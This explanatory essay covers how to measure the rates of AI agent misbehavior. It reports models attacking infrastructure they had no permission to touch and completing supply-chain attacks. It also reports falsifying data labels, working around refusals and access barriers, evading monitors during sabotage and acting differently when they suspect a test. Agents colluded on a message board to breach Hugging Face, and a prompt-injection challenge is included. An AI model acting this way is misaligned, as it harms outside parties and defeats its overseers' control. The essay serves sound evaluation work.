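How far testers have to extrapolate depends on the harm they are worried about. A test of ordinary size can show how often a chatbot gives sloppy answers. But if an agent could irreversibly destroy a company's data, even one failure in a billion runs may matter, and testers would probably have to estimate that rate from far fewer runs.

### Harms that average out and harms that don't

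In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much. All that matters then is the model's average behavior over a period longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do damage that later improvements can't make up for.

Two hypothetical agents show the difference. One wastes $10 in 10% of its tasks, and the other loses $1 million in one task out of a million. Both cost an average of $1 per task. Over a million independent tasks, the first agent will almost certainly cost between $990,000 and $1,010,000. The second has a 37% chance of costing nothing and a 26% chance of costing $2 million or more. A large company might be able to absorb such losses and plan with the average. A small company that would go bankrupt after a single $1 million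 loss needs to know the chance of at least one such loss, which is 63%.

How fast an error spreads also matters, because one that is harmless in a single run can be high-stakes if it reaches thousands of runs before anyone can correct it.

The table matches five threats with the measures that fit them.

| Threat | Measure | What testers also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Many small harms in ordinary use | Per-sample rate, weighted by traffic and severity | How common each scenario is and how bad each harm is |
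| A person who retries one harmful request | Any-of-k rate for retries | How many tries that person can make |
| One irreversible act anywhere in a deployment | Any-of-k rate for fresh draws | The total number of runs |
| Misbehavior in particular circumstances | Rate in the worst scenario, or share of scenarios above a threshold | How often those circumstances arise |
| A stable disposition to misbehave | Rates within and across scenarios | Which differences between scenarios should matter |

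### Small harms in ordinary use

When harms are small and frequent, their total matters most. If scenario i makes up a share w_i of traffic, a sample there is bad with probability p_i, and a bad sample does harm s_i on average, then the expected harm per sample is Σ w_i p_i s_i, which is the per-sample rate with each scenario also weighted by severity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has figures for a rough calculation of this kind. In a deployment simulation, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol redid the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. A monitor graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

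| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% | 30% |
| Severity 3 | 0.063% | 0.135% | 53% |

If a severe act counts the same as a minor one, Astra does 30% less harm than Sol. The reduction is about 40% if a severe act counts 100 times as much, and about 50% if it counts 1,000 times as much. Someone has to choose these weights, because testing can't determine them.

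A weighted total can still hide a change for the worse. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, and a company with many passwords on its servers may care more about that than about the total. OpenAI also cautions that the results reflect its internal use more than use by outside customers, whose tasks differ.

### A person who keeps trying

When the threat is someone who keeps asking for one particular harmful answer, the right measure is the any-of-k rate over retries, with k set to the number of tries they can realistically make.

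A small change in k can reverse which of two models is safer. Model B from the earlier examples always misbehaves in 2 of 100 scenarios, and Model C misbehaves with probability 0.1 in 10 of the 100. If someone picks a scenario at random and tries it twice, the chance of at least one misbehavior is 2% for Model B and 1.9% for Model C. With three tries, it is still 2% for Model B but rises to 2.7% for Model C.

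If people differ in persistence, testers should calculate the rate for each group and then average the rates, weighted by group size. Suppose 90% of people try once and 10% try 100 times. Model A, with a probability of 0.02 everywhere, gives at least one harmful answer to 10.5% of people. Putting the average number of tries, 10.9, into the formula would give 19.8%, because this spreads the persistent people's tries across everyone.

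OpenAI reports some of its results for Astra by number of attempts. On a set of 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. In a separate test with attackers that adapt during a conversation, the model passes only if it withstands every attack within the attacker's budget.

Neither test shows how many attempts real attackers can make, which depends on their time and money and on how soon the company blocks their accounts. If attackers share what works, all of them can use one success, so k should be the total number of attempts they make.

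### One irreversible act

If a single act could do irreparable damage, it doesn't matter which user or scenario leads to it. Every run in the deployment counts as an independent draw, so a rate of one in a million per run gives a 63% chance of at least one such act in a million runs.

Getting that chance below 1% would require a rate below about one in 100 million. A developer would need about 300 million runs without a failure to establish such a rate with 95% confidence by testing alone.

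OpenAI's simulation is far too small for this purpose. Neither Astra nor Sol received a severity-4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. But zero flags in 54,218 tasks only rules out rates above about one in 18,000, so there could still be about 55 such acts in a million tasks. The zero count also assumes that the monitor would detect such a plan.

A safeguard can lower the rate below what testing can confirm. If a monitor stops 99% of irreversible acts, a model that attempts one in every million runs completes one in every 100 million. This calculation holds only if the monitor stops 99% of the acts the model would actually attempt. OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, so a monitor that catches nearly all careless mistakes might still miss deliberate sabotage.

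### Particular circumstances

Some misbehavior appears only under particular conditions, such as an impossible task, so its average rate over ordinary traffic may be close to zero. Someone whose agent is about to face those conditions needs the rate in that scenario. If they can't tell which of several scenarios the agent will face, they can use the worst rate among them or the share of scenarios whose rate exceeds a threshold.

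OpenAI's card includes two tests of such conditions. The first used the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent proves it broke into a system by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

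UK AISI ran the other test, which gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. These included supply-chain attacks, which slip harmful code into software that other people rely on. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%.

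The choice of threshold can depend on how often the circumstances arise. Someone who expects them to arise 100 times and accepts a 5% chance of an incident needs an elicitation probability below about one in 2,000. At 0.4%, or two cases in 500, the chance of at least one incident in 100 runs is 33%, so the more explicit instructions probably aren't enough by this standard. This is uncertain because that result is compatible with rates from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

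A worst-scenario rate covers only the scenarios that somebody thought to include. UK AISI based its simulation on attacks that models had already made on real software projects. The institute warned that spotting new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

### Claims about a model's disposition

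OpenAI also claims more broadly that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", which implies predictions about situations nobody has tested. To support this claim, testers need many scenarios as well as repeated samples of each. If a model misbehaves every time in one scenario and never in similar ones, something about that scenario is probably responsible. A low rate that persists across many changes of wording and setting is better evidence of a general tendency, even though each result looks less alarming.

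*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests built to look for such changes. The scenarios vary the purpose of the research a model is helping with, the type of activity, the model's autonomy and whether it faces replacement. The paper still lists scenario coverage among its limitations. UK AISI likewise says that its tests for sabotage of safety research can't rule it out, partly because they covered a limited number of scenarios. UK AISI's hacking exercise in July had the same weakness, because its 122 runs covered only two simulated networks.

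Results for Astra and Sol are available from several tests. The last row comes from Help Net Security's report on UK AISI's simulation, and the others come from OpenAI's card.

| Behavior | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 0% | 5% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 19% | 64% |
| Attacking infrastructure with a planted flag | 0% | 55.4% |
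| Following improper instructions on a planted message board | 0% | 52% |
| Falsifying data labels | 0.17% | 36% |
| Severe misbehavior in simulated coding work | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Completing a supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra did better in six of the seven tests, which is considerable support for OpenAI's claim. The unweighted average is 7% for Astra and 31% for Sol, but it doesn't show that Astra did worse in one test, which involved some of the most serious misconduct. OpenAI also chose or designed most of the tests, although it built at least the first two after Astra's training was complete.

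Astra seems to falsify labels less often when the prompt explains the consequences. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found 17 cases of falsified labels in 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified none, compared with about 34 cases expected at the original rate.

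In 41% and 51% of Apollo's samples at the two highest levels of reasoning effort, Astra also wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could have a low rate in every test scenario and a high one in real use.

### The scenarios behind 29.2%

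UK AISI published its simulation results on September 28, 2026. According to Help Net Security, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's rate is well above the 12% in OpenAI's card, even though completing an attack seems to be a stricter criterion than the card's, which covers a broader range of malicious actions. Neither account explains the difference. The institute may have changed the scenarios or tested a different version of the model.

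Neither account gives the number of distinct scenarios the runs covered, which affects how far the result generalizes. If the institute ran each model once on each of 480 different scenarios drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's average rate over similar scenarios would be about 25% to 33%.

If the runs were instead split across four scenarios, with 120 runs each, Astra might have attacked every time in one, a sixth of the time in another and never in the other two. The average would again be 29.2%, but adding a fifth scenario could change it to anything from 23% to 43%, and more runs of the same four scenarios wouldn't narrow that range.

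Either way, the result shows that Astra carries out such attacks fairly often in some simulated situations. That is a serious concern for anyone planning to leave it unattended in a hacking test with an open internet connection. The result doesn't show that Astra is nearly five times as prone as Sol to overstep its instructions in general, and the other tests in the table suggest that it isn't.

The simulation's automated reply may have affected Astra more than the other models. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the reply told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of Astra's attacks but none of Sol's, so Astra's 29.2% is a poor estimate for a deployment where someone reads and answers its questions.

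Astra may also have attacked partly because it noticed that the environment was fake. UK AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, but says the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. In earlier real incidents, models from another company wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits.

The rates may not apply to Astra's successor either. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Those runs are strong evidence that the model can break into that network when told to, but they don't measure how often it attacks without permission.

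### Agents that influence one another

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board in a shared software repository, and about 700 joined the attack.

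The share of agents that took part depends on which agents one counts:

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the experiments | Tens of thousands | A few percent at most |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

None of these figures estimates the probability that an isolated agent would attack Hugging Face, because the agents influenced one another. One agent set up the board. Another found working Hugging Face credentials and, the next day, a way to make the company's servers reveal unrelated data. After a third agent reproduced this method and posted it, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. The 58% therefore doesn't have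 the margin of error of three percentage points that it would have if the 1,200 agents had acted independently.

When this many agents influence one another even weakly, their runs give much less information about the average than independent runs would. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents, 1,200 runs are as informative as 92 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are as informative as two.

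Dependence between agents also changes the risk. Suppose OpenAI runs agents in batches of 1,000. In 2% of batches, the agents find a way to communicate and 600 of them join an attack. In the rest, none attack. The per-sample rate is 1.2%. If the agents acted independently at the same rate, nearly every batch would include about a dozen separate attackers. So for the same per-sample rate, communication makes an attack in any given batch much less likely but much larger when it happens.

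Testers should therefore count a group of agents that can affect one another as one sample. By that count, the incident is one bad sample, or a few at most, which is too few to calculate a useful rate. Testing agents one at a time wouldn't solve the problem. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

Tests can still measure the steps that lead to such an attack, using a different measure for each step. On the ExploitGym problems with planted flags, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would include about 20 attempts. One attempt may be enough to start a message board, so the any-of-k rate for fresh draws fits this step. How far an attack then spreads depends on the share of agents that follow what they read. OpenAI tested this with a planted board,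 which it had repeatedly revised to provoke bad behavior. The share was 52% for Sol and zero for Astra.

### Six thousand failed attempts

Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to trick it into revealing a secret. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal credentials or execute commands because of an email.

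If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 6,000 would put the success rate below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. That is a good result for a personal assistant, but a rate just below that limit would still mean about 500 leaks for a company whose assistants receive a million such emails.

The attempts weren't fully independent, since each person made about three on average and probably reused ideas. If we count people instead of attempts, the result suggests that fewer than one person in 670 would succeed with a similar effort. It is weak evidence about rare experts. If one person in 1,000 had the skill to succeed, a random group of 2,000 people would have a 14% chance of including none of them. A professional who could spend weeks on the task may not have taken part.

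All 6,000 attempts also had the same target, so the challenge measured retries by many people on one scenario. Its result can't be used to estimate the rate for other assistants built on Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's computer-use test, an automated attacker succeeded against that model, without additional safeguards, at least once in 11 of 14 scenarios. The two results are compatible because the attacker, the assistant's tools and its instructions all differed.

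Willison thinks the result suggests that developers have made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an assistant where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. Both conclusions are reasonable. The challenge is good evidence that casual attackers will usually fail against this assistant, but high-stakes use would require a bound on much rarer successes by much better attackers.

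### Objections to the scheme

Any-of-k rates are informative because no deployment has unlimited runs, even though the rates approach 100% with enough tries. Over a billion runs, a failure rate of one in a million per run makes at least one failure practically certain, while a rate of one in a trillion gives a 0.1% chance.

Developers often can't predict how many runs there will be, but they can publish the number of runs at which the chance of at least one failure reaches 50%. For independent runs, this is about 0.69 divided by the failure rate per run, so a rate of one in a million gives about 690,000 runs. Users can compare that number with how many runs they plan to do.

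Another objection is that scenarios written to provoke misbehavior have no natural frequency, so their rates can't predict how often misbehavior will happen. OpenAI makes this point about several of its own tests. The objection is decisive for small harms in ordinary use but weaker for attacks, because attackers choose their scenarios and will use a rare one if it works.

For accidental triggers, testers can at least work out how rare the circumstances would have to be. Astra attacked in 12% of UK AISI's runs where the instructions left the scope unclear. If a company runs a million agents and wants to expect less than one such attack, at most about eight of those runs can happen under similar conditions. The company may not know the true number, but it can judge whether eight is plausible. Anthropic's models accidentally had internet access in several hacking tests, even though that condition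 sounds unlikely.

Ordinary users may need only a low average. Someone who gives Astra ten coding tasks like those in OpenAI's simulation has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least one severe flag, and may reasonably need no other figure. For someone who gives it ten tasks every working day for a year, the chance is about 79%, if the flags are spread evenly over users. If the flags cluster, most users will see fewer and a few will see many more, so a user with unusual work needs the rate for that kind of work.

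A user's own calculation doesn't include harm to other people. Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's tests, and the average OpenAI user could have had a good experience on the day Hugging Face's servers were attacked.
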